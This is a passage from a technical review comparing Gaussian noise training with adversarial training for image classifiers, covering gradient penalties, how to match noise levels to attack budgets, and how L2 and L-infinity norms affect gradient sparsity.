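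Helland and VanHoudnos introduced the Fisher trace as a convenient upper bound on the TRADES penalty, but it is also the penalty that small Gaussian noise imposes. Their experiment therefore compared the noise penalty with the adversarial one, and both produced recognisable features. The L1 penalty produced better images, but this does not show that it is the better penalty, because they gave it 64 times the weight that the first-order formula prescribes and gave the Fisher penalty only its nominal weight. They also judged the images by eye.

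Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) applied the L1 penalty to ImageNet in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They trained a Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, on clean images only, with the penalty at 1.5 times its first-order weight. They compared it with an adversarially trained Swin-B under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Accuracies are in per cent, and attack budgets are in the L-infinity norm.

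| Training | Clean images | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

A heavier penalty raised the last figure to 52.48 per cent but lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the penalty reached 39.60 per cent and adversarial training 42.05. The gap widens with the budget, as one would expect if the penalty captures only the first-order part of adversarial training. Measurements along the attack direction support this explanation. The two ImageNet networks had similar gradient norms and curvature at the clean image, but a short way along the attack direction the curvature rose much more in the penalised network.

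The two robust networks had very similar gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the gradient's size at each pixel with the strength of the edges in the image. The average correlation was 0.57 for both robust networks and −0.44 for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network did have more near-zero gradient entries, nearly all of them in the green channel. Still, a penalty at clean images was enough to produce the same alignment with edges, so the rest of adversarial training does not seem necessary for that alignment.

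They also tried the reverse, training the class-score gradients to match the image's edges without penalising the gradients' size. This network resisted 35 per cent of the attacks at 4/255. Evidently, penalising either the direction or the size of the gradients can improve the other.

Earlier attempts to train with gradient penalties had lagged far behind adversarial training, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the gap to the ReLU. Under the penalty, a ResNet-50 with ReLUs reached only 6.82 per cent robust accuracy, but replacing them with a smooth alternative raised this to 30.00 per cent. Under adversarial training, the same change raised it only from 31.60 to 32.64 per cent. Noise training also seems to work with ReLUs, since the smoothed classifier that Kaur and colleagues used for painting was a ResNet-50, which normally has them. This is probably because adversarial training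 and noise training both evaluate the loss some distance from the clean image, which captures jumps in slope that a derivative at a single point misses.

Researchers still use gradient penalties to relate different methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which studies how to make gradient-based explanations stable, treats a squared L2 gradient penalty and adversarial training as two ways to reduce the same curvature.

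### Between the average and the worst case

If noise training and adversarial training are two ends of a scale, one could train networks at points in between and watch how their gradients change. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, defined such a scale. For a chosen distribution of perturbations, their objective is

( E over δ of L(x + δ)^q )^(1/q)

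At q = 1, the objective is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the worst perturbation matters. For a linear classifier with exponential loss and Gaussian noise, the objective is the loss multiplied by exp(qσ²‖w‖²/2), so raising q has the same effect as raising the noise variance.

Deep networks behave differently. Rice and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in three ways and estimated the loss objective, where lower is better, for perturbations distributed uniformly over an L-infinity ball of radius 0.03.

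| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random perturbations | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Training on random perturbations gave the lowest loss up to q = 10, but its worst-case loss was ten times higher than that of adversarial training. However, the perturbations had a standard deviation of only about 0.017 per pixel, far below the 0.25 to 1.0 that Kaur and colleagues used, so the table does not show how a network trained on heavy noise would compare.

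Other work also covers cases between random noise and a full attack. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, analysed the worst perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of pixel space. As the subspace grows, the perturbation goes from random noise to a full attack, and their bounds on robustness change smoothly, provided the decision boundary is not too curved. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) requires a classifier to be correct on all but a small fraction of perturbations. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this as a compromise between fragile average-case training and overly conservative worst-case training.

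Nobody appears to have measured input gradients along any of these scales. Rice and colleagues trained some networks at intermediate values of q, mostly on handwritten digits because the estimates take a lot of computation, but they report losses rather than gradients. The closest evidence is from *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024), which compares only the two ends, using networks trained on ImageNette with either Gaussian noise or adversarial perturbations. Noise training gave cleaner saliency maps than ordinary training, but they looked much worse than those from adversarial training. Srinivas and colleagues found that alignment under noise training peaks at intermediate noise levels, so the size of that gap probably depends on which noise level and adversarial budget are compared.

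## What noise level matches what adversarial budget?

A network trained with heavy noise may have better gradients than one trained with a small adversarial budget simply because its training was stronger. A fair comparison therefore requires converting the noise level σ into a budget ε. Several conversions look reasonable, but for the same photograph they can give budgets that differ by a factor of several hundred.

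### Equal length

The most obvious approach is to make the perturbations equally long. For a 224 by 224 colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 would match a budget of σ√d, or about 194. The budget of 3 that Santurkar and colleagues used on ImageNet would match σ of about 0.0077, or two steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

Neither match is sensible. No pixel value is more than 0.5 from mid-grey, so every photograph is within 0.5√d = 194 of a plain grey rectangle. An adversary with a budget of 194 could turn every training image into that rectangle, leaving the network nothing to learn. Yet the smoothed ImageNet classifier still labelled 57 per cent of photographs correctly at σ = 0.5. Noise of σ = 0.0077, by contrast, is barely visible.

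### Equal penalty

For small perturbations, one can instead match the penalties that the two training methods place on the gradient. With two classes and the TRADES form of adversarial training, this gives ε = σ for any number of pixels.

With more than two classes, the adversarial budget that matches noise level σ is ε = σ√(tr F / λmax), where F is the Fisher matrix and λmax is its largest eigenvalue. The square root is at most 3 for ten classes and at most about 32 for a thousand, but it stays close to 1 when only two classes are likely.

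Ordinary adversarial training has no such constant factor. Its first-order penalty is εg, where g is the gradient's length, and the noise penalty in Bishop's simplified form is σ²g²/2. The two penalties shrink the gradient equally strongly when their derivatives with respect to g are equal, at ε = σ²g. At σ = 0.1, the matching budget is 0.1 if the gradient has length 10 and 0.01 if it has length 1. The matching budget therefore falls as the gradient shrinks during training.

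### Equal distance to the decision boundary

Another option is to compare what the perturbations do to the prediction. Suppose that a classifier is linear and an image lies at a distance r from its decision boundary. Only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary can carry the image across, so noise of level σ causes an error with probability e = Φ(−r/σ). Solving for the distance gives

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(e)

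Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this formula to explain why adversarial perturbations are so small. If a linear classifier misclassifies 1 per cent of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, its decision boundary is only 0.23 from the original image. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 5.5, more than 20 times that distance.

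The certified radius of a smoothed classifier follows the same formula. With two classes it is R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where p = 1 − e is the probability of the winning class under noise. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because a linear classifier with the same probabilities changes its answer just beyond R. The formula is a guarantee for a smoothed classifier, but for a network that runs once on the clean image it is a prediction that depends on the boundary being nearly flat.

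Ford and colleagues tested that prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1 per cent of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from it most, because its boundary was farther from the images than its error rate in noise implied. Both training methods increased noise tolerance and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training increased tolerance more and adversarial training increased distance more. Two networks that match on one measurement may therefore differ on the other.

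The prediction also applies to individual boundaries. For example, with noise of σ = 0.08, 0.1 per cent of the noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle", which implies a boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that class succeeded at 0.189, while an attack free to choose any class needed only 0.024. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits was another exception, because it resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise.

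Fawzi and colleagues showed that if the boundary is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the worst-case one to change the label, where d is the input dimension. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel has a length of about σ√d, so the σ needed to change the label is of the same order as the distance to the boundary. If the attacker can search a random m-dimensional subspace, the factor falls to √(d/m). On ordinary networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the average ratios they measured were within 10 per cent of the prediction, even when m was a hundredth of d.

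These results explain why matching Gaussian noise to an adversarial perturbation of equal length overstates the noise's strength. The match counts the full length of the noise, including the part that points in directions that do not affect the prediction. The factor √d reflects how large that part is.

| Matching rule | Budget for σ = 0.5 | Noise level for ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length, 224 by 224 colour image | 194 | 0.0077 |
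| Equal small-perturbation penalty, two classes, TRADES | 0.5 | 3 |
| Distance to the boundary, 1 per cent errors in noise | 1.16 | 1.29 |

The last row depends on the error rate. At 16 per cent the distance equals σ, and at 0.1 per cent it is 3.1σ. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results fall in a similar range. Of the three noise levels they tried, σ = 0.25 certified the most images at a radius of 0.5, σ = 0.5 at radii of 1 and 2, and σ = 1 at a radius of 3. Each of these radii is two to four times the noise level that did best there.

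Another reason to prefer these ratios to equal length is that they stay the same when the resolution changes, provided the perturbation is smooth. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels shrinks an image from 224 to 32 pixels across and divides both the noise level σ and the L2 length ε of any smooth perturbation by 7, so ε/σ doesn't change. But √d, the ratio that equal length would require, drops from 388 to 55. By the same calculation, a budget of 3 on ImageNet becomes about 0.43 at CIFAR-10's resolution, and σ = 0.5 is much heavier noise for a small image than for a large one. Cohen and colleagues also pointed out that the content of larger images remains visible at higher noise levels.

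### An example with an exact answer

For simple data, one can find the matching budget without any approximation. Take two equally common classes with Gaussian distributions, means μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ, where

μ = (1, 0.2), Σ = diag(1, 0.01)

The first feature is strong but variable. The second is one-fifth as strong but more reliable, since its mean is twice its standard deviation. The best ordinary classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ = (1, 20), so its gradient points almost entirely along the second feature.

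With noise, the best weights are again

w = (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ μ

For an L2 adversary, a linear classifier gets an image right only if its score wᵀx is on the correct side of zero by more than ε‖w‖. The score multiplied by the label has mean wᵀμ and variance wᵀΣw, so the accuracy under attack is

Φ( (wᵀμ − ε‖w‖) / √(wᵀΣw) )

Setting the derivative to zero, and choosing the scale of w to remove a constant, gives μ − εw/‖w‖ = Σw. Moving the middle term to the other side gives

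(Σ + (ε/‖w‖) I) w = μ

This is the same as the noise solution when the adversarial budget is ε = σ²‖w‖. The formula is the same as for a linear classifier with the exponential loss, although this adversary minimises accuracy rather than maximising that loss. Restricting the search to linear classifiers does not exclude a better classifier here, because *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) showed that linear classifiers are optimal for Gaussian data under norm-bounded attacks. An L-infinity budget would give different weights.

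| Noise level σ | Matching budget ε | Gradient direction | Angle from μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0.05, 1.00) | 76° |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | (0.10, 1.00) | 73° |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | (0.72, 0.69) | 33° |
| 1 | 0.54 | (0.93, 0.37) | 10° |
| ∞ | 1.02 | (0.98, 0.20) | 0° |

Both methods turn the gradient away from the faint feature and towards μ, and at matching strengths they give exactly the same direction. The derivation holds for any number of features, including three or more, where the two methods could easily have turned the gradient through different directions. With only two features, a match might seem inevitable, since any gradient that turns from one direction to the other must pass through every direction in between.

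As the noise level goes to infinity, the matching adversarial budget approaches 1.02, the length of μ. An adversary with that budget can move both class means to the same point. If the budget is larger, a classifier that ignores the image does better than any linear one. Noise never removes all the information, so no noise level corresponds to a budget above 1.02.

The ratio of ε to σ also varies with σ, even for a linear classifier. It is about 0.2 at σ = 0.01, rises to 1.0 at σ = 0.1, and falls to 0.54 at σ = 1, so no single ratio can convert every noise level to its matching adversarial budget.

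The example also tests the equal-length rule. Suppose the image has another 150,526 pixels that carry no information about the class. Both methods give these pixels zero weight, so σ = 0.5 still matches ε = 0.28. But the noise now has length 194, about 700 times the matching budget. Matching the lengths would mean comparing ε = 0.28 with σ = 0.0007, which is so little noise that the gradient is almost the same as after ordinary training. The experiment would then seem to show that only adversarial training aligns gradients, even though the two methods have identical solutions on this data.

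### How general is the match?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, studied the same kind of data by a different route. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class by maximum likelihood while an L2 adversary moved the images, and then classified with the fitted distributions. For budgets up to some limit, the fitted mean stays correct and each variance s becomes

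s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ is large for small budgets. When 1/λ is small compared with s, this adds about 2/λ to the variance, just as noise of σ² = 2/λ would. With larger budgets, it adds more to large variances than to small ones, whereas noise adds the same to all. In the two-feature example, 1/λ = 0.25 turns the variances into 1.46 and 0.31, and the gradient ends up 32° from μ. Noise of σ = 0.5 turns them into 1.25 and 0.26 and leaves it 33° away. The two objectives therefore differ in detail but have nearly the same effect on the gradient.

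Ilyas and colleagues also proved that adversarial training reduces the worst-case angle between the gradient and μ, meaning the largest angle over all choices of μ. Noise does too, because this angle depends only on the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, and adding σ² to both brings the ratio closer to 1. For the variances in the example, noise of σ = 0.5 lowers the worst-case angle from 79° to 41°.

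The effect requires the features to have different variances. If all the variances are equal, the ordinary gradient already points along μ, so neither method can improve it. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) showed that for two equally common classes of this kind, the best ordinary classifier is also the most robust one.

They also found that a third class can break the correspondence. Suppose three classes lie along a line and the middle one is slightly rarer than the others. As the budget grows, the most robust classifier abruptly stops predicting the middle class, because an adversary can push every image out of a middle region narrower than 2ε, so such a region adds no robust accuracy. As noise grows, the best middle region instead shrinks smoothly to nothing. Some noise levels therefore produce a narrow middle region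 that is not optimal for any budget. Image classifiers usually have many more than three classes, so an exact match is unlikely for them.

### Strength on corrupted images

Experiments on real images show how much the chosen strengths affect a comparison. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, then tested them on images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression. For each method, they tried a range of strengths and kept the one that worked best on the damaged images. The table gives the networks' accuracies in per cent.

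| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, damaged | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| Adversarial, L2 budget | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |

Adversarial training did better than noise training that added noise to every image, but worse than noise training that left half the images clean. The comparison somewhat favours noise training, because Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions tested. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to every image helped greatly against the noise corruptions but made the network worse on the weather and digital ones. Adversarial training improved the average in every category, although it did worse on fog and contrast changes.

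Kireev and colleagues attributed the weakness of constant noise to what they called σ-overfitting. They measured the loss of a CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.05 while varying the test noise from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just below the training level and rose on both sides, so the network did worse on clean images than on noisy ones. The adversarially trained network had no such dip. They explained the overfitting by noting that noisy training images form a thin shell around the clean one, and a low average loss on the shell doesn't guarantee a low loss inside it.

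The effect was stronger on ImageNet-100. When every image had noise added, the best noise level was σ = 0.001, the lowest tested and about a quarter of a step on the 0–255 scale. Mixing in clean images only partly solved the problem. The mixed network's loss peaked at a test noise of about σ = 0.2, where it was 1.6 times as high as at σ = 0.45.

If noise training undersamples the region around the clean image, a poor gradient there may be due to σ-overfitting rather than a real difference between random and adversarial perturbations. Ford and colleagues drew σ at random for each image, between zero and a maximum, instead of fixing it. On CIFAR-10, they found that noise training did slightly better overall than adversarial training on corrupted images, whereas Kireev and colleagues found the opposite with constant σ.

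The adversarial budget matters just as much. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) reported in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that L-infinity adversarial training could make networks much worse on damaged images. Kireev and colleagues attributed such findings to large budgets. On CIFAR-10, training with the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255 gave 73.8 per cent accuracy on damaged images, slightly below ordinary training, while a budget of 1/255 gave 82.7 per cent.

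Their best settings also give a rough empirical conversion. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on corrupted images was highest with an L2 budget of 0.1 for adversarial training, and with a noise level of 0.05 on every image or 0.1 on half of them for noise training. These values are within a factor of two of each other, although the noise was 28 to 55 times as long as the adversarial perturbations. Because the settings were compared by accuracy, their similarity does not show that the gradients agree.

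The small-perturbation penalty, which applies at the clean image, evidently does not explain these gains alone, even when both methods are used at modest strengths. In an earlier version of the paper by Kireev and colleagues, a network trained with an explicit gradient penalty scored between 78 and 79 per cent on damaged CIFAR-10 images, less than either method achieved.

### Noise training as a defence

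Noise training also makes networks harder to attack, but less so than adversarial training. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The improvement is limited partly because tolerance to noise generalises poorly. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9 per cent of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images.

A theorem that holds for any classifier links errors on noisy images to the adversarial vulnerability of those images. If a fraction e of an image's noisy copies are errors, with e below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(e) of an error. At σ = 0.25, a network must get no more than 2.3 per cent of the copies wrong for the typical copy to be at least 0.5 away from any error. The theorem does not cover the clean image itself.

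With enough data, noise training may be a much stronger defence. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task to approximate unlimited training data. Restricting attacks to valid images removed 90 per cent of adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect on unrestricted attacks. Most of the remaining errors were near the true class boundary, where people also find the images difficult. It is unclear how far this applies to photographs, whose true class boundaries are unknown.

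*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) uses Gaussian noise on the input as a baseline for noise added inside the network, which is shaped to match the changes that an attack causes there. On small pictures of clothing, input noise of σ = 0.45 did about as well as the internal noise against weak and moderate attacks but worse against strong ones. Combining input noise of σ = 0.25 with the internal noise worked better than either alone. These networks used noise at prediction time as well as in training, so the results do not isolate the effect of training. Random outputs can also make a network look more robust than it is, unless the attacker averages over the noise.

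### Choosing a match for gradients

Giving the noise and the adversarial perturbation equal length is a good way to test whether direction matters at a given size. But in high dimensions, noise of that length is far too weak to have much effect, so equal length is a poor basis for comparing the gradients that the two training methods produce.

The other rules mostly put ε between half of σ and about three times σ. That range is narrow enough for choosing which networks to train, but too wide to establish that two of them are equally strong. The best final way to match networks is by their measured distance to the decision boundary, because it describes the trained networks themselves and does not require small perturbations or a flat boundary. One would train several networks with each method, attack clean test images to find the nearest errors, and compare gradients between networks with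 similar clean accuracy and similar typical distances to those errors.

Noise training improves noise tolerance more than it improves distance, so it would be wise to repeat the comparison with networks matched on the noise level that causes a 1 per cent error rate. If alignment differs under both matches, strength alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Training for the noise-trained networks should also include clean or lightly noised images, because otherwise σ-overfitting could spoil their gradients at clean images.

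By the 1 per cent rule, the noise levels of 0.25 to 1.0 that Kaur and colleagues used for painting correspond to budgets of about 0.6 to 2.3. Many ImageNet photographs have higher error rates in noise, which would make the matching budgets even smaller. All these budgets are below the 3 that Santurkar and colleagues used for their image generator, so unusually strong training probably does not explain why the noise-trained networks produced recognisable pictures.

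## Does the choice of norm change the gradients?

The conversions between noise levels and budgets were based on budgets that limit the L2 norm, but much adversarial training uses an L-infinity budget. If the two budgets produce different gradients, noise training might share a mechanism with one form of adversarial training but not the other.

### Why Gaussian noise resembles an L2 budget

The density of Gaussian noise depends only on the noise's length, so no direction in pixel space is more likely than any other. For example, one rotation of pixel space describes an image as a sum of wave patterns instead of a grid of pixels. Noise that is independent across pixels is also independent across these waves, with the same σ. An L2 budget has the same symmetry, because the perturbations it allows fill a ball.

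The perturbations in an L-infinity budget of ε fill a cube whose edges are parallel to the pixel axes. The cube extends a distance of ε from its center along any single pixel's axis, but ε√d to its corners, where all d pixels change. An L-infinity adversary can therefore cancel a faint pattern spread over the whole image much more easily than a strong pattern in a few pixels.

*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives an example of how large the difference can be. Two classes have means μ and −μ, and each of the d pixels varies independently with standard deviation 1. Suppose μ is either 6 in one pixel and zero elsewhere, or 6/√d in every pixel. Both versions of μ have length 6, so the two problems are equally hard under Gaussian noise or an L2 adversary. An L-infinity budget of 6/√d cancels the spread-out pattern,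 and no classifier can do better than guessing. When d is large, the same budget hardly affects the concentrated pattern, and the best classifier makes fewer than one error in a hundred million images.

The L1 penalty on the gradient appears only when an adversary picks out the corners of the cube. Noise drawn uniformly from the same cube has independent entries with variance ε²/3, so for small ε its penalty is the same as that of Gaussian noise with σ = ε/√3.

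### The two-Gaussian example with an L-infinity budget

The earlier example had two classes with means μ and −μ, where μ = (1, 0.2), and feature variances of 1 and 0.01. For this kind of data, Dan and colleagues simplified a result by Bhagoji that gives the best robust classifier under any norm. The adversary shifts the two class means towards each other by the allowed vector z that makes the classes hardest to tell apart. The best weights are those of an ordinary classifier for the shifted means:

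w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where z minimises (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) over ‖z‖ ≤ ε

When Σ is diagonal, the expression is a sum with one term per feature, and an L-infinity budget lets the adversary shift each feature independently. It moves every mean towards zero by ε, or all the way to zero if the mean is smaller than ε. The weights are therefore

wᵢ = sign(μᵢ) max(|μᵢ| − ε, 0) / Σᵢᵢ

Dobriban and colleagues call this soft-thresholding the mean. The table shows the result for the example, along with the noise level that gives the same gradient direction.

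| L-infinity budget ε | Weights | Gradient direction | Matching noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 20) | (0.05, 1.00) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.9, 10) | (0.09, 1.00) | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | (0.85, 5) | (0.17, 0.99) | 0.16 |
| 0.19 | (0.81, 1) | (0.63, 0.78) | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0) | (1.00, 0.00) | none |

At ε = 0.2, L-infinity training gives the faint feature zero weight. Noise training can't produce this solution, because it only increases the variance that divides each mean, which never makes a weight exactly zero. As the noise grows, the gradient's direction approaches that of μ, (0.98, 0.20). The L-infinity gradient reaches that direction at ε ≈ 0.198, then keeps turning until it lies entirely along the first feature.

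For smaller budgets, some noise level matches the L-infinity solution, but only because there are two features. If we add a third feature with mean 0.1 and variance 1, no noise level reproduces the L-infinity solution for any budget above zero. The third feature has the same variance as the first, so noise shrinks both weights by the same factor, and the third weight stays at a tenth of the first. An L2 budget also preserves this ratio, but an L-infinity budget of 0.05 lowers it to about a nineteenth, and a budget of 0.1 reduces the third weight to zero.

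Even so, all three methods weaken the faint, reliable feature relative to the strong, variable one. Noise training and L2 adversarial training do so because the faint feature has a small variance, while L-infinity adversarial training does so because the faint feature has a small mean.

Linear regression shows the same contrast. With squared error, Gaussian noise on the inputs adds exactly σ²‖w‖² to the expected loss, which is the ridge regression penalty. Ridge regression shrinks all the weights but leaves them non-zero. Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many to zero. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods with adversarial training on data from 442 diabetes patients. Training with an L-infinity budget gave almost the same weights as lasso. Training with an L2 budget gave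 weights much like those of ridge regression, but a large enough budget made every weight zero, which ridge regression never does. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (2024) extends the theory of these sparse solutions to generalised linear models, such as logistic regression.

### From sparse weights to sparse gradients

In a linear classifier the weights are the gradient, so sparse weights mean a sparse gradient. A deep network's gradient depends on the weights of all its layers and changes from image to image, so we need a separate argument to show that it is sparse.

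Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, began with one-layer networks. They defined a feature's strength as the average of its value multiplied by the label, which is μᵢ in the two-Gaussian example. They proved that, on average, a step of L-infinity adversarial training shrinks the weights of features with strength below ε, and shrinks them faster the weaker the feature is.

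Chalasani and colleagues tested deep networks by measuring integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a straight path from a blank image to the real one and multiply it by the change in each pixel. They scored sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all entries have the same size and approaches 1 when a few dominate. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial training raised the index by 0.081, while an L1 penalty on the network's weights raised it by only 0.022 and reduced accuracy more. In logistic regression on spam emails, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.17 and 0.15. We would expect this pattern if adversarial training acts on the input gradient, which coincides with the weights only in a linear model. But they trained no networks with L2 budgets or noise, so their results can't show that the norm was responsible.

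### A theorem for two-layer networks

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk and colleagues proved a result for two classes and ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They replaced adversarial training with a close variant that minimises

average loss + ε · TV + λ · (weight decay)

Weight decay is the usual penalty on squared weights. TV, the nonlocal total variation, measures how far the network's score f can move in the wrong direction within the budget. An image of class 0 contributes

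[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of f(x + δ) − f(x) ] / ε

and an image of class 1 contributes the largest fall in the score, also divided by ε. For small ε, each contribution is close to the dual norm of the gradient.

The theorem concerns what happens as the number of training images n and the number of hidden units m grow while ε and λ shrink. The trained networks then have a subsequence that converges to a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such functions, the limit is one that minimises

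E‖∇f(x)‖* + α B(f)

Here ‖·‖* is the dual norm and α is the limit of λ/ε. The Barron semi-norm B(f) measures complexity as the least weight decay needed for a network of unlimited width to represent f. With an L-infinity budget, the first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient, which favours sparse gradients. With an L2 budget, it is the average L2 norm, which does not favour individual pixels.

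The proof needs several assumptions:

- The budget must shrink more slowly than 1/√n (by slightly more than a logarithmic factor) and 1/√m. For example, m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3) would do.
- The ratio λ/ε must approach a positive, finite limit.
- The loss must not change arbitrarily fast with the score, and constant classifiers must do strictly worse than the best one.
- Both classes must have continuous densities, and the data must have positive density throughout a bounded region.
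- Some function with a finite Barron semi-norm must reach the lowest expected loss.

The density assumption is a poor fit for photographs, since most combinations of pixel values look like static and never occur as natural images.

The variant also differs from standard adversarial training, which maximises the loss itself. The variant adds the largest harmful change in the score to the ordinary loss. The two agree in special cases, such as the loss |f − y| with scores between 0 and 1, but not for cross-entropy. Lunk and colleagues expect standard adversarial training to have a similar limit, with the loss gradient in place of the score gradient, but they have not proved it.

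Cross-entropy meets the theorem's conditions on the loss, but when both classes are possible everywhere, only the log odds of the two classes minimises the expected loss. The choice of norm therefore makes no difference with unlimited data. It does matter for losses like |f − y|, where any score from 0 to 1 is equally good if both classes are equally likely. With finite data, many functions fit about equally well even under cross-entropy, so the norm probably still matters in practice, but the theorem does not cover that case.

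Lunk and colleagues showed the effect of the norm in a two-dimensional example. They assigned labels inside a central square by a fair coin toss, so the data did not determine where the decision boundary should run there. The boundary ran mostly parallel to the axes with an L-infinity budget and roughly diagonally with an L2 budget. Both boundaries were much simpler than the one from ordinary training.

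### Measuring sparsity in deep networks

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on real images from CIFAR-10 with a range of L-infinity budgets, five times for each budget. They also examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. As the budget grew, the average L1 norm of the gradient fell and more gradient entries were below fixed thresholds. The gradients became sparser even at small budgets that barely changed accuracy.

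These two measurements don't establish sparsity, because dividing the whole gradient by ten would also produce both. Hoyer sparsity avoids the problem. For a gradient g with d entries it is

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all the gradient's entries have the same size and 1 when only one is non-zero, and rescaling the gradient doesn't change it. For the three-pixel gradient (2, −1, 2), the L1 norm is 5, the L2 norm is 3, and the Hoyer sparsity is about 0.09. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the L-infinity budget on both datasets. Few of the ImageNet gradient entries were exactly zero, but most were very close to it.

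The most informative test repeated the CIFAR-10 training with L2 budgets. The L1 norm of the gradient again changed with the budget, but Hoyer sparsity stayed about the same and even fell as the budget grew. Varying the weight decay in ordinary training also had little effect on Hoyer sparsity. So the extra sparsity seems to come from the L-infinity norm and not from adversarial training in general. The comparison covers only one architecture and one dataset, but it agrees with the theorem and the two-Gaussian example. The result also suggests that noise training should leave Hoyer sparsity roughly unchanged, which nobody appears to have tested.

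### Are sparser gradients more useful?

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, noticed by eye that L-infinity adversarial training produced loss gradients that were very sparse but broken up, while L2 training produced smoother, less sparse ones.

They then tested how well the gradients ranked CIFAR-10 pixels by importance. In one test, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how much its accuracy dropped. A good ranking causes a large drop. In the other test, they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a good ranking causes only a small drop.

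Larger budgets lowered accuracy on ordinary images but mostly improved the rankings. The exception was the plain gradient of L2-trained networks when the lowest-ranked pixels were replaced. At equal accuracy, L2 training was slightly better at finding the most important pixels, and L-infinity training was much better at finding unimportant ones, which makes sense because a sparse gradient marks most pixels as unimportant. Kim and colleagues scaled the budgets for both norms to run from 0 to 1, but this does not make the attacks equally strong, so the comparison at equal accuracy is more reliable.

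Sparser gradients can also be less stable relative to the class scores. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal and colleagues measured the Gini index and relative output stability of plain gradients. Relative output stability compares the change in a saliency map with the change in the class scores. Despite its name, a lower value means a more stable map.

| Dataset | Gini, ordinary | Gini, adversarial | Stability, ordinary | Stability, adversarial |
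|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11.03 | 13.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 2.74 | 2.88 |

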